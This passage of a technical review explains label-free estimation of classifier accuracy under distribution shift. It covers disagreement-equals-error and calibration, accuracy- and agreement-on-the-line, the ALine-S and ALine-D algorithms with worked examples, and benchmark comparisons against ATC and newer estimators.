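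κ = 1 always satisfies the assumption, because at least one network must be wrong wherever two disagree. At κ = ½ the second term vanishes and the bound is very tight. But networks with different data and initializations disagree on 34.8% of images, while their two error rates add up to 67.2%, so κ must be at least 0.52. The bound then allows a standard deviation of nearly 0.1, about six times the observed value. The theory therefore does not yet explain why a single pair works so well.

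### A shorter proof and the charge of circularity

Kirsch and Gal argued that the theorem is much simpler than it looks. Suppose someone treats an ensemble's confidences as the true probabilities of the classes and picks an answer at random according to them. The answer is class *k* with probability *q*ₖ, and by assumption class *k* is correct with probability *q*ₖ, so the predicted accuracy is Σₖ *q*ₖ². This is also the probability that two random runs agree. Expected disagreement is therefore the ensemble's own predicted error, and the GDE holds if that prediction is right on average.

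In the proof, *S* is the ensemble's confidence in the correct class for a randomly drawn input, and its average is the expected accuracy of a run. *T* is the ensemble's confidence in a random run's answer for a randomly drawn input, and its average is the expected agreement. Class-aggregated calibration is equivalent to *S* and *T* having the same distribution. Their averages are then equal, so expected accuracy equals expected agreement.

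If the ensemble's confidence in class 0 is 0.8, *T* is 0.8 with probability 0.8 and 0.2 with probability 0.2, for an average of 0.68. If class 0 is correct 60% of the time, *S* is 0.8 with probability 0.6 and 0.2 with probability 0.4, for an average of 0.56. Subtracting these averages from one gives a disagreement of 0.32 and an error of 0.44. CACE is the total difference between the two distributions, which here is |0.6 − 0.8| + |0.4 − 0.2| = 0.40. Because CACE is a total difference between two distributions, Kirsch and Gal concluded that it can never exceed 2, whereas Jiang and colleagues had given the number of classes as the upper limit.

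The proof doesn't involve a second network. A single network's output probabilities also give a predicted error, which is correct if the network is calibrated. Jiang and colleagues make the same point in the final version of their paper. Disagreement has the practical advantage of requiring only the networks' answers, so it also works when their probabilities are unavailable.

An appendix to *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) gives another derivation, which connects the GDE to bias and variance. Variance measures how much the runs' answers scatter around their average, and squared bias measures how far that average is from the label. Expected disagreement equals the variance, while expected error equals half the sum of squared bias and variance. The GDE therefore holds exactly when squared bias and variance are equal, which again follows from a calibration condition.

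Kirsch and Gal's main objection is that justifying the method by calibration is circular. The ensemble has to be calibrated on the new data, and checking this requires the labels that the method is supposed to make unnecessary. Anyone who has those labels can measure the error directly. Without them, one can only assume that calibration carries over from labeled data to the new data.

Kirsch and Gal tested this assumption in their experiment with 25 wide residual networks. As they added more disputed images and disagreement rose, CACE, ECE and a class-wise version of CACE all got worse, even on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, and they were worse still on CINIC-10. The gap between error and disagreement, however, flattened out. Kirsch and Gal ruled out the simplest explanation, that too few images were left to make a difference, because on CINIC-10 the first group had 50,000 images and each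 later step added about 10,000. Calibration also deteriorated in this way for ensembles of several architectures on ImageNet, and on PACS after fine-tuning on photographs.

This result is consistent with the theorem, because an upper bound can rise while the quantity it bounds stays the same. But it shows that CACE predicts the size of the gap poorly within one dataset, even though CACE tracked the gap well across training setups. Kirsch and Gal concluded that the regularity is real but that these calibration measures do not explain it.

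After reviewing a preprint of Kirsch and Gal's paper, Jiang and colleagues added a caveat to the final version of their own. They concede that they do not know in advance when an ensemble will be well calibrated, and that having to verify this with labels "would defeat the purpose" of the method. They add that calibration seems safe to assume for in-distribution data. This is a reasonable defense of the theorem as an explanation, since the theorem links two regularities that researchers had observed separately. It helps users less, because they can often hold out some labeled in-distribution data and most need the estimate on data from a new source.

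### Calibration on changed data

More recent studies suggest that calibration on ordinary data is unlikely to carry over to shifted data by itself. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested ensembles of ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Between the ordinary test images and the most severely corrupted version of them, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 57.5% and ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.206. These ensembles were still the best-calibrated models in the comparison.

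*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) examined more realistic changes, such as new hospital scanners, staining methods and camera locations. Earlier papers had disagreed about whether ensembles are better calibrated than their members. Across eight tasks, Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of three models were better calibrated on the changed data, whichever correction method they used. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, which start from large pre-trained networks, did best. But improving calibration under shift often worsened it on in-distribution data.

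One of their recommendations is to apply temperature scaling to each member before combining them. It divides a network's raw scores by a constant chosen on labeled data, making its probabilities more or less extreme. This doesn't change which class scores highest, so it cannot change how often two networks disagree or the CACE of an ensemble that counts votes. Temperature scaling may therefore improve the ensemble's probabilities without bringing disagreement closer to error.

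Temperature scaling also has limits. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested it on classifiers built on foundation models for satellite images, fitting the constant on clean images and then adding artificial clouds. For one model, ECE under moderately severe cloud was 0.400 without the correction and 0.403 with it. Ensembles reduced calibration error somewhat, but it remained large.

All three studies measure calibration mainly by ECE, and none tests the theorem's condition directly. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of methods for predicting accuracy on changed data, did measure CACE. It was low on ImageNet, much higher on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of the same objects, and higher still on RxRx1, which contains cell images from new laboratory batches. The study also tested how well an agreement-based method ranked models by accuracy. The rank correlation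 (1 is perfect) was 0.926 on ImageNet-R and 0.979 on RxRx1, so the ranking was better where calibration was worse. Yu and colleagues concluded that agreement can be useful without calibration. But a good ranking doesn't require disagreement to equal error, and the method they tested relies on the straight-line relationship between agreement before and after a shift.

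## Straight lines linking agreement before and after a shift

The GDE estimates accuracy as equal to agreement, which is often wrong on shifted data. Agreement-on-the-line is a looser relationship in which agreement and accuracy can differ, as long as the same straight line relates each one's value before the shift to its value after. Baek and colleagues found it while following up on accuracy-on-the-line, an earlier finding about accuracy alone.

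### The accuracy line

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations of them and their intermediate checkpoints. They plotted each model as a point, with its ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and its OOD accuracy on the vertical axis, both on the probit scale. On many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

Some shifts were very mild. CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2 and ImageNet-V2 are new test sets that researchers built by copying the original collection procedure as closely as they could, yet a standard ResNet still loses 8 to 9 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10.1. Other shifts came from artificial corruptions such as fog, or from real changes in where and when cameras took the pictures. The table shows how well a straight line fits the accuracies, measured by R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. R² is 1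 if every point lies on the line.

| OOD data | What changes | R² of the accuracy line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | Rebuilt test set | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | Rebuilt test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Rebuilt test set | 0.996 |
| CINIC-10 | Photographs from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10-C Fog | Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| FMoW | Satellite images from later years | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pre-trained models | Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.881 |
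| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.536 |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.40 |

(For FMoW, OOD accuracy is the accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world. For iWildCam, the measure is an average F1 score over species, which is noisy because many species are rare.)

The good fits are surprising because the models are so different. They include dozens of network designs, nearest-neighbor classifiers, random forests and logistic regression. Miller and colleagues also varied model size, training length and the amount of training data, in one case from 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10. All of these changes moved models along the same line.

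The line usually lies below the diagonal, meaning models do worse on the new data. Suppose its slope is 0.9 and its intercept is −0.3 (invented but realistic numbers). A model with 95% ID accuracy has a probit value of 1.645. Multiplying by 0.9 and subtracting 0.3 gives 1.180, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of 88.1%. A model with 90% ID accuracy would have an OOD accuracy of 80.3%.

Older theory did not predict this. It limits the difference between ID and OOD accuracy to some measure of the distance between the two data sources, so the two accuracies must be nearly equal when the distance is small, but OOD accuracy could be almost anything when it is large. The models on these lines have OOD accuracies that clearly differ from their ID accuracies and are still highly predictable.

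Miller and colleagues point out that replacing some of a good model's answers with random guesses is an easy way to move it off the line. With ten classes and half of the answers replaced, the 95% model above drops to 52.5% on ID data and about 49% on OOD data, where the line would give about 40%. So the line is an observation about the models people actually train, not a mathematical law for all classifiers. Miller and colleagues conjectured that on shifts such as CIFAR-10.1, models trained in the standard way on ID data alone are within one percentage point of it.

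### Where the accuracy line breaks down

On Camelyon17, the slides from a new hospital, there was hardly any linear trend. Randomness between training runs was not the only cause, since R² was still only 0.39 after averaging ten runs of each model. Altering the colors of the training slides to imitate differences between hospitals raised R² to 0.77 without averaging and 0.95 with it. However, all the models trained this way had fairly high ID accuracy, so it is unclear whether weaker models would follow the same trend.

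The choice of ID test set can matter too. Wildlife cameras take pictures in bursts, and an earlier version of iWildCam put pictures from the same burst in both the training set and the ID test set. There, fine-tuned models formed a nearly vertical line because their ID scores were all high while their OOD scores varied a lot. Miller and colleagues thought the near-duplicates might be responsible, which seems plausible, since a model can score well on a near-duplicate by remembering the original.

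The line depends on the group of models as well as on the shift, and pre-training sometimes changes it. ImageNet networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or FMoW fell on the same line as networks trained from scratch, but those fine-tuned on iWildCam formed a separate one. ImageNet networks that classified CIFAR-10 pictures without any training on CIFAR-10 also formed a separate line. It was closer to the diagonal, which suggests that part of the usual drop in accuracy comes from training on CIFAR-10 itself.

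Models with better ID accuracy can even do worse on OOD data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can produce this negative correlation.

### Why the accuracy line needs labels

Someone who already has the line for a shift can predict a new model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy alone. But drawing the line requires measuring the OOD accuracy of several models, which requires the missing OOD labels.

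A line fitted to one shift can't be relied on for another, because the slope and intercept vary from shift to shift. Miller and colleagues suggest that when one shift has a linear trend, similar shifts probably have one too, but this doesn't give the new line's slope or intercept.

### The agreement line

Baek and colleagues drew the same kind of plot using agreement, which requires no labels. Each point is now a pair of models, with the pair's ID agreement on the horizontal axis and its OOD agreement on the vertical axis, both on the probit scale.

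They found three regularities:

1. When ID and OOD accuracy have a strong linear relationship, so do ID and OOD agreement.
2. In that case, the agreement line has nearly the same slope and intercept as the accuracy line.
3. When the relationship for accuracy is weak, the relationship for agreement is weak too.

The second regularity makes the agreement line useful for predicting accuracy. With the invented line from before, two networks that agree on 90% of ID inputs would agree on 80.3% of OOD inputs, and a network with 90% ID accuracy would have 80.3% OOD accuracy. A user can therefore fit the line to agreement and then apply it to accuracy, as the algorithms ALine-S and ALine-D do.

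The third regularity helps a user recognize when not to use the method. If the agreement points are scattered, the accuracy points probably are too, and no line will give a good prediction. This partly answers Kirsch and Gal's complaint that checking the GDE's calibration condition requires the missing labels, because a user can check whether agreement is linear without any OOD labels. The user must still assume that the two lines coincide.

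None of this follows from the definition of agreement, since a shift could make all the networks give the same wrong answers. The lines match only if the networks' errors spread out by the right amount as they become more common.

### The original measurements

Baek and colleagues used at least 150 models for most shifts and about 50 for ImageNet-V2. Many came from the collection that Miller and colleagues had trained. The models included 467 CIFAR-10 networks of 36 types, from small networks meant for phones to ResNets with 101 layers, as well as 161 networks for FMoW, 157 for iWildCam and 269 for Camelyon17. The CIFAR-10 networks could form more than 100,000 pairs, but for the plots Baek and colleagues matched each network with one other at random, which gave as many agreement points as accuracy points.

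They pooled pre-trained networks with networks trained from scratch in their main results because the two groups followed the same trends on the shifts they chose. Miller and colleagues found separate lines for the two groups on iWildCam, so it is worth checking whether the trends match in any new application.

Straight lines often fit agreement about as well as they fit accuracy. When the corruption was "spatter", which makes pictures look splashed, R² was 0.96 for accuracy and 0.95 for agreement. On Camelyon17, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a precise line.

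Comparing two kinds of noise tests the third regularity more cleanly, because the networks and the underlying pictures stay the same. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 test pictures, R² for accuracy was 0.44 with noise that was independent from pixel to pixel and 0.93 with noise that had the same correlations between pixels as the pictures. Baek and colleagues repeated the comparison for agreement and also found a stronger trend with the correlated noise.

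The pattern also appeared outside image classification. Baek and colleagues took 99 models that answer questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and tested them on questions about Amazon product reviews. The answers are stretches of text, so they are usually scored with F1, which gives credit for partial overlap. To measure agreement, they scored each model's answers as if another model's answers were correct. Agreement in general can be thought of this way, as the accuracy a model would have if another model had written the labels. The linear fit had an R² of 0.89 for the models' true scores and 0.94 for their agreement.

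Baek and colleagues describe the slopes and intercepts of the two lines as closely matching, so they may differ slightly. On the invented line, raising the slope from 0.90 to 0.95 increases the predicted OOD accuracy of a model with 95% in-distribution accuracy from 88.1% to 89.7%. Keeping the slope at 0.90 and lowering the intercept by 0.1 reduces the prediction from 88.1% to 86.0%.

### Why this does not follow from the GDE

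Agreement-on-the-line holds for many pairs of models whose agreement and accuracy are far apart, so it can't be fully explained by the two being equal. If they are equal on both ID and OOD data for pairs of runs of the same training procedure, the two lines match because each pair's agreement is the same number as its accuracy.

Some of these pairs cannot satisfy the equality. Suppose one network is right on 95% of inputs and the other on 75%. The first must be right and the second wrong on at least 20% of inputs, so they agree on at most 80%, which is below their average accuracy of 85%. In general, if one network makes more than three times as many errors as the other, their agreement is lower than their average accuracy. Random pairs from a collection of 467 very different networks will often have error counts this unequal.

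For 468 random pairs of models, Baek and colleagues subtracted agreement from average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, with everything on the probit scale. For most pairs the gap was not close to zero on either dataset, and for some it was more than one probit unit. But the gap on CIFAR-10.1 was almost perfectly proportional to the gap on CIFAR-10.

This proportionality follows from the two lines being the same. Write *a* for the slope and *b* for the intercept, and let all quantities be on the probit scale. Then

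average OOD accuracy = *a* × average ID accuracy + *b*

OOD agreement = *a* × ID agreement + *b*

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes *b*:

OOD gap = *a* × ID gap

For example, suppose the networks with 95% and 75% ID accuracy agree on 78% of ID inputs. On the invented line, their OOD accuracies are 88.1% and 62.1%, which average about 75%, and their OOD agreement is 65.4%. Using the agreement rate itself to estimate their average OOD accuracy would give a figure about ten percentage points too low. The line would still predict both OOD accuracies correctly, because both networks are on the accuracy line and the pair is on the agreement line.

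The equation also shows that when the lines match, an ID gap of zero implies an OOD gap of zero. Two networks that satisfy the GDE on ordinary data will then also satisfy it on the shifted data. However, the lines can match even if no pair satisfies the GDE anywhere.

Agreement-on-the-line also holds for two checkpoints of the same training run, for example one network saved early in training and again at the end. The calibration theorem of Jiang and colleagues does not apply to such pairs, because they do not come from independent runs. Baek and colleagues concluded that explaining the agreement line requires a different theory.

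### Classical models

Neural networks and older methods share the accuracy line on several shifts. Baek and colleagues tested whether they also share the agreement line on CIFAR-10-C Fog, CIFAR-10.2 and FMoW. The older methods included random forests, nearest neighbors, support vector machines and linear models, all working directly on the pixels. Each pair came from the same family, such as two random forests.

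The accuracies of all the families lay along a common line, but their agreements did not. Neural networks had the agreement slope closest to the slope of the accuracy line. The other families generally had different slopes, so a line fitted to the agreement of random forests would predict their accuracy wrongly, even though their accuracy is predictable. But the random features method, which feeds many randomly chosen image features into a linear classifier, also had a slope similar to that of the accuracy line on some shifts, such as CIFAR-10.2.

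This rules out the simplest explanation for the match, that it depends only on the shift. The random forests were tested on the same foggy pictures as the networks, and their accuracy fell along the same line, but the agreement between pairs of forests did not. The way networks' errors overlap must therefore play some part. Nakkiran and Bansal had found that kernel methods and single decision trees satisfy the agreement property on data from the training source, so models that satisfy it there may still not show a matching line after a shift.

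Later work suggests that the phenomenon is not specific to neural networks, as Baek and colleagues had concluded from these results that it was. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025), in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, found matching lines for linear classifiers on artificial data when the data and the size of the shift met certain conditions. Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, found them for linear classifiers that take their inputs from a pre-trained network instead of from raw pixels. A linear model can evidently have a matching agreement line if its inputs are suitable, and the raw pixels in the original comparison may not have been.

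## Turning agreement into a predicted accuracy

Baek and colleagues built two algorithms, ALine-S and ALine-D, on the agreement line. Both need several models trained for the same task, some labeled ID examples and unlabeled OOD inputs, and both return an estimated OOD accuracy for every model.

### ALine-S

The simpler algorithm, ALine-S, has four steps.

1. Measure each model's accuracy on the labeled ID examples.
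2. For every pair of models, count how often the two give the same answer, once on the ID inputs and once on the OOD inputs.
3. Apply the probit transform to all these agreements and fit a straight line that predicts a pair's OOD agreement from its ID agreement.
4. Transform each model's ID accuracy, multiply it by the slope of the line, add the intercept, and transform the result back into a percentage.

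Only the first step uses labels, and they are all ID labels.

For CIFAR-10C Fog, Baek and colleagues measured an agreement line with a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. A network with 95% ID accuracy has a probit value of 1.645, so ALine-S computes 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.192, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of 88.3%. The line through the true accuracies had a slope of 0.834 and an intercept of −0.228, which gives 87.4%, so the estimate would be about one percentage point too high for a network exactly on that line.

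On CIFAR-10.2, the same calculation gives 87.6% from the agreement line and 83.6% from the accuracy line, an error of four points. Baek and colleagues compared the slopes of the two lines on six shifts with strong trends, and CIFAR-10.2 was the only one where the difference was statistically significant. On all six shifts, the published agreement line lies above the accuracy line for any ID accuracy over about 62%, so ALine-S will tend to slightly overestimate the accuracy of reasonably good models.

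### ALine-D

ALine-S gives the same estimate to any two models with the same ID accuracy, even if one is much less accurate on the shifted data. It uses a model's OOD answers only to help fit the line, whereas ALine-D also uses them to estimate that model's accuracy.

It starts from the gap equation of the previous section: if the two lines match, the difference between average accuracy and agreement on OOD data is the slope *a* times the same difference on ID data. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the transformed ID accuracies of two models and *w*₁ and *w*₂ their unknown transformed OOD accuracies. Moving the OOD agreement to the right-hand side gives

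(*w*₁ + *w*₂)/2 = OOD agreement + *a* × [(*u*₁ + *u*₂)/2 − ID agreement]

with both agreements on the probit scale. The user can compute everything on the right, so call it *b*₁₂.

With two models there is one equation and two unknowns. Any increase in *w*₁ can be offset by a decrease in *w*₂, so the equation gives only their average. A third model adds one unknown but two equations, because it forms a pair with each of the others:

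*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 2*b*₁₂

*w*₁ + *w*₃ = 2*b*₁₃

*w*₂ + *w*₃ = 2*b*₂₃

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third leaves 2*w*₁ on the left, so

*w*₁ = *b*₁₂ + *b*₁₃ − *b*₂₃

Three is therefore the smallest number of models for which the system has a unique solution.

In an invented example, three models have ID accuracies of 95%, 90% and 85%, and the agreement line is the one for fog.

| Pair | ID agreement | OOD agreement on the line | Observed OOD agreement | *b* |
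|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 91% | 82.3% | 80% | 0.948 |
| 1 and 3 | 87% | 77.1% | 75% | 0.861 |
| 2 and 3 | 85% | 74.6% | 75% | 0.781 |

For model 1, *w*₁ = 0.948 + 0.861 − 0.781 = 1.028, which corresponds to an accuracy of 84.8%, whereas ALine-S gives 88.3%. Both pairs that include model 1 agree about two percentage points less often than the line predicts, while the pair without it agrees slightly more often. ALine-D therefore attributes the shortfall to model 1. Its estimates for models 2 and 3 are 80.7% and 75.6%, within about one percentage point of the ALine-S estimates.

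This attribution can be wrong, because the same agreements could arise if model 1 stayed accurate in the fog while the other two started making the same mistakes. ALine-D would then lower its estimate for model 1, the most robust of the three, because it assumes that errors spread out under the shift as the matching lines imply.

With more than three models, there are more equations than unknowns. Ten models, for example, give 45 equations, one for each pair. Real pairs never lie exactly on the line, so these equations are usually slightly inconsistent. ALine-D solves them by least squares, choosing the OOD accuracies that minimize the sum of squared discrepancies. In a large collection, the estimate for a model is roughly twice the average *b* of its own pairs minus the average *b* of all pairs.

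### Rival estimators

Most competing methods need only the model being evaluated. They use its confidence, which here means the probability a single network assigns to its top answer, not the share of votes in an ensemble.

- **Average confidence** is the mean of these probabilities over the OOD inputs. If the mean is 0.88, the estimated accuracy is 88%.
- **Difference of confidences (DoC)** starts from the ID accuracy and adds the change in average confidence. If ID accuracy is 90% and average confidence falls from 0.96 on ID data to 0.88 on OOD data, the estimate is 82%.
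- **Average thresholded confidence (ATC)**, which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, sets a threshold so that the share of ID examples above it equals the ID accuracy. The estimate is the share of OOD inputs above the same threshold. If 90% of the ID examples but only 79% of the OOD inputs exceed it, the estimate is 79%.

Average confidence is an accurate estimate only if the network is calibrated on the new data. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) points out that the average can exceed the true accuracy after a change in conditions. DoC corrects for overconfidence on ID data but assumes that the overconfidence is the same on the new data. ATC uses only the number of inputs on each side of the threshold, so the exact probabilities matter less, but it still assumes that the relationship between confidence and correctness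 is the same on the new data.

The fourth rival is naive agreement, which takes the OOD agreement of two models as the estimate of their average accuracy.

### Errors on ten shifts

Baek and colleagues compared the methods by mean absolute error, the average distance between estimated and true OOD accuracy. The table gives this error in percentage points. For the three confidence-based methods, they reported the better of the results with and without temperature scaling, which gives these methods a slight advantage.

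| Shift | Naive agreement | Average confidence | DoC | ATC | ALine-S | ALine-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 5.98 | 4.51 | 3.87 | 1.21 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 5.42 | 8.23 | 7.64 | 4.35 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 6.70 | 66.2 | 11.50 | 1.14 | 2.08 | 2.06 |
| CIFAR-10C Fog | 3.47 | 4.47 | 3.93 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10C Snow | 2.57 | 5.94 | 5.49 | 1.31 | 1.97 | 1.32 |
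| CIFAR-10C Saturate | 4.14 | 2.03 | 1.51 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| FMoW | 8.99 | 2.89 | 2.60 | 1.53 | 1.44 | 1.30 |
| RxRx1 | 8.69 | 2.46 | 0.75 | 2.97 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Camelyon17 | 6.79 | 13.30 | 13.57 | 11.93 | 8.31 | 5.47 |
| iWildCam | 7.35 | 4.46 | 5.02 | 12.12 | 6.01 | 4.95 |

On the first eight shifts, which have strong linear trends, ALine-D is off by an average of 1.5 points, compared with 5.7 for naive agreement, which takes agreement at face value.

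The improvement over ATC is much smaller. ATC has an average error of 1.9 points on the same eight shifts, and most of the difference comes from RxRx1, the cell images from new laboratory batches. Without RxRx1, ALine-D and ATC have nearly equal average errors of 1.65 and 1.72 points, and ALine-S is slightly worse than both.

ATC did best on two of these shifts. Its error was only 0.01 points lower than ALine-D's on Snow, but little more than half of ALine-D's on ImageNet-V2. The mismatch between the agreement line and the accuracy line probably explains most of ALine's error on ImageNet-V2. For a model with 80% ID accuracy, the agreement line predicts 70.7% and the accuracy line 68.7%. This two-point difference is about the average error of both ALine algorithms. On CIFAR-10.2, the mismatch of about four points is also close to the average error. If the mismatch does cause most of the error,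 adding more models would not help much on either shift, because it would only locate the wrong line more precisely.

When Baek and colleagues plotted estimated against true accuracy, ATC was generally inaccurate for models that did poorly on the OOD data, a weakness that is partly hidden in these averages. ALine-D worked equally well for good and bad models. They suggest this is because ATC uses information only from the model under evaluation, whereas ALine-D uses information from the whole collection of models for each estimate.

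### When agreement is not on a line

ALine-D's errors rise to about five points on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, where the trends are weak. That is several times its usual error on the other shifts, but its predictions can still be informative on Camelyon17, where ID accuracy is a poor guide to OOD accuracy.

Baek and colleagues wrote that ALine-D still beat earlier methods on these two datasets and that this deserved further study. ALine-D clearly did beat them on Camelyon17, but on iWildCam plain average confidence did slightly better, with an error of 4.46 points against ALine-D's 4.95.

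ALine's more important advantage here is that a poor linear fit warns users that its predictions may be unreliable. The line explained only 23% of the variation in OOD agreement on Camelyon17 and 42% on iWildCam. ATC had errors of about 12 points on the same datasets but gave no comparable warning.

The warning matters because errors can be much larger than five points when the trend is weak. In *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) measured an error of 11.99 points for ALine on CIFAR-10 images with random pixel noise. The error fell to 2.34 points after they adjusted the networks to the noisy images, which also requires no labels.

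This check is useful even if you don't need an accuracy estimate. If agreement is on a line, Baek and colleagues recommend choosing the model with the highest ID accuracy, because it is likely to have the highest OOD accuracy too.

### Where to get the models

ALine's main practical drawback is that it requires several models, so someone who wants to evaluate one network has to find or train others. On ImageNet-V2, Baek and colleagues used publicly available networks, but there may be none for a specialized task.

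They therefore tried saving copies of a single network, called checkpoints, during training. For CIFAR-10, they kept the answers of a ResNet18 after every fifth epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and for ImageNet, those of a ResNet50 after every epoch. ALine-D's average error across the checkpoints was 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNet-V2, a little less than twice the error with separately trained models. The larger error is reasonable given that checkpoints avoid dozens of training runs, but they only help if someone saved them or can repeat the training.

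Baek and colleagues tested how many models ALine-D needs by drawing random subsets of different sizes, starting with the minimum of three. On CIFAR-10.1, the error was high for the smallest subsets but dropped quickly as they grew. On ImageNet-V2, it started at about 2.5 points and declined slightly. On Fog, it was below 1.8 points even with three models, and adding more did not reduce it. Baek and colleagues concluded that fewer than 15 models are generally enough if agreement is on the line.

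There was no clear rule for choosing the networks. On CIFAR-10.1 and Fog, 20 networks of different designs gave better estimates than 20 of the same design. But on FMoW, with ten networks in each group, the same-design group gave better estimates.

ALine-D also worked outside image classification. For the 99 question-answering models that Baek and colleagues tested on Amazon reviews, its average error was 0.028 on the 0-to-1 F1 scale. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* later applied both algorithms to fine-tuned foundation models.

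### ALine in a recent benchmark

ODP-Bench, by Yu and colleagues, is the most extensive recent comparison that includes agreement-on-the-line. It covers ten estimators, 29 OOD datasets and 1,444 trained models, with 30 to 120 models for most datasets. Many earlier comparisons relied on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but ODP-Bench also includes changes in image backgrounds, camera locations and demographic groups. For example, models trained to classify hair color mostly on photographs of blond women and dark-haired men are tested on photographs of blond men.

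Yu and colleagues found that most of the ten estimators work well on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts. Earlier papers probably reported results that were too favorable, because they tested mostly on synthetic corruptions. The agreement-based estimator still ranked models well on at least two natural shifts, RxRx1 and ImageNet-R.

Ranking models by accuracy is easier than predicting their accuracies, and it is a particularly weak test of ALine-S. As long as the slope is positive, ALine-S ranks models in order of their ID accuracy, so a high rank correlation would show that ID accuracy is a good guide to OOD accuracy, but not that the agreement line has the right slope and intercept. ALine-D can rank models in a different order from their ID accuracy, so ranking does test it to some extent.

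ALine-D still ranks accuracies very well in one test where the model stays the same and the data change. Baek and colleagues used it to predict a single ResNet18's accuracy on every type and severity of corruption in CIFAR-10-C, with 29 other networks as companions. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.995 with the true accuracies, compared with 0.98 for a rival method called ProjNorm. ProjNorm trains a second network on the first one's predicted labels for the new images and measures how far the two networks differ.

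### Newer estimators without ALine

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 propose estimators that need only one model, or one model and a general-purpose helper. Their comparisons often include ATC but leave out ALine, so it is hard to say whether the new estimators outperform ALine.

*ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) uses a network's raw scores instead of probabilities, because converting the scores into probabilities discards information. It learns from labeled ID data which regions of the score space tend to contain correct answers. On CIFAR-10.2, one version of the method was off by 0.61 points and the other by 4.19, compared with 4.59 for ATC. On CIFAR-10C, ATC was better than both versions.

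*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine existing estimators on 18 shifts. Naive agreement was the worst. Its error averaged 14.9 points and reached 31 points on one group of shifts. The average error was 12.3 points for average confidence and about 8.5 for ATC. The best of the nine was COTT, at 6.7 points. It compares the mix of classes a model predicts on the new data with the mix of true labels in the ID data.

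Their own method, FRAP, averaged 6.5 points. It resembles naive agreement, but the second model is always CLIP, a network trained on a very broad collection of images and captions. FRAP blends CLIP's class probabilities with those of the evaluated model, scores how well the evaluated model matches this blend on each image, and then applies a threshold as ATC does.

Treating CLIP's answers as the correct labels, which amounts to naive agreement with a very different model, gave an error of 10.3 points. Ordinary naive agreement gave 14.9, as would be expected if CLIP makes fewer of the same mistakes. But when Li and colleagues replaced CLIP's output with random probabilities, FRAP's error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly below ATC's. Much of FRAP's accuracy must therefore come from the evaluated model's own confidence and the threshold.

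When class sizes are unequal, networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, as Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. A single correction for all classes can give the right overall accuracy on ID data but fail when the class frequencies change. Their tool, MOVAL, fits a separate correction for each predicted class. On 197 shifts in photographs and skin images, this reduced ATC's average error from 4.38 to 3.50 points. On a test set with only the two rarest of ten classes, it reduced the average error by about the same proportion, from 27.0 to 21.7 points, but the remaining error was still large.

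In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared 12 scores that each need only one model's outputs. They excluded agreement between models, noting that many such methods need several models or changes to a network's design. The best score overall was the nuclear norm of the model's table of output probabilities, which is high when the model is confident and spreads its answers over many classes. When they followed one model across many test sets, the nuclear norm explained on average 98% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 89% for ATC.

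The nuclear norm was also better at ranking models on the same test set, mainly because ATC was unreliable. On Camelyon17, the rank correlation was 0.77 for the nuclear norm and 0.11 for ATC, although ATC did slightly better on the ImageNet shifts. However, converting the nuclear norm score into an accuracy requires another fitted line, which Deng and colleagues obtained from artificially corrupted copies of labeled images. The nuclear norm also becomes less reliable when some classes are much more common than others.

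The ranking of methods also depends on the kind of shift. DoC was among the weaker methods in both 2026 comparisons above, but *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) found that it performed very well under covariate shift.

*Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trains an estimator on a pool of reference models with known accuracies so that it can adapt quickly to a new model. This still requires a collection of models, but the work of building it is shared among all later evaluations. Methods such as *ODD* (2025) compute a bound on the error instead of a best guess.

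Errors from different papers are not directly comparable. On the natural variants of CIFAR-10, ATC was off by about 12 points in Li, Zhao and colleagues' comparison. On CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, it was off by 1.2 and 4.4 points in Baek and colleagues' tests and by 1.3 and 4.6 in Liu and colleagues'. One likely reason is that Li, Zhao and colleagues included networks from different stages of training, and ATC predicts poorly for networks with low OOD accuracy.

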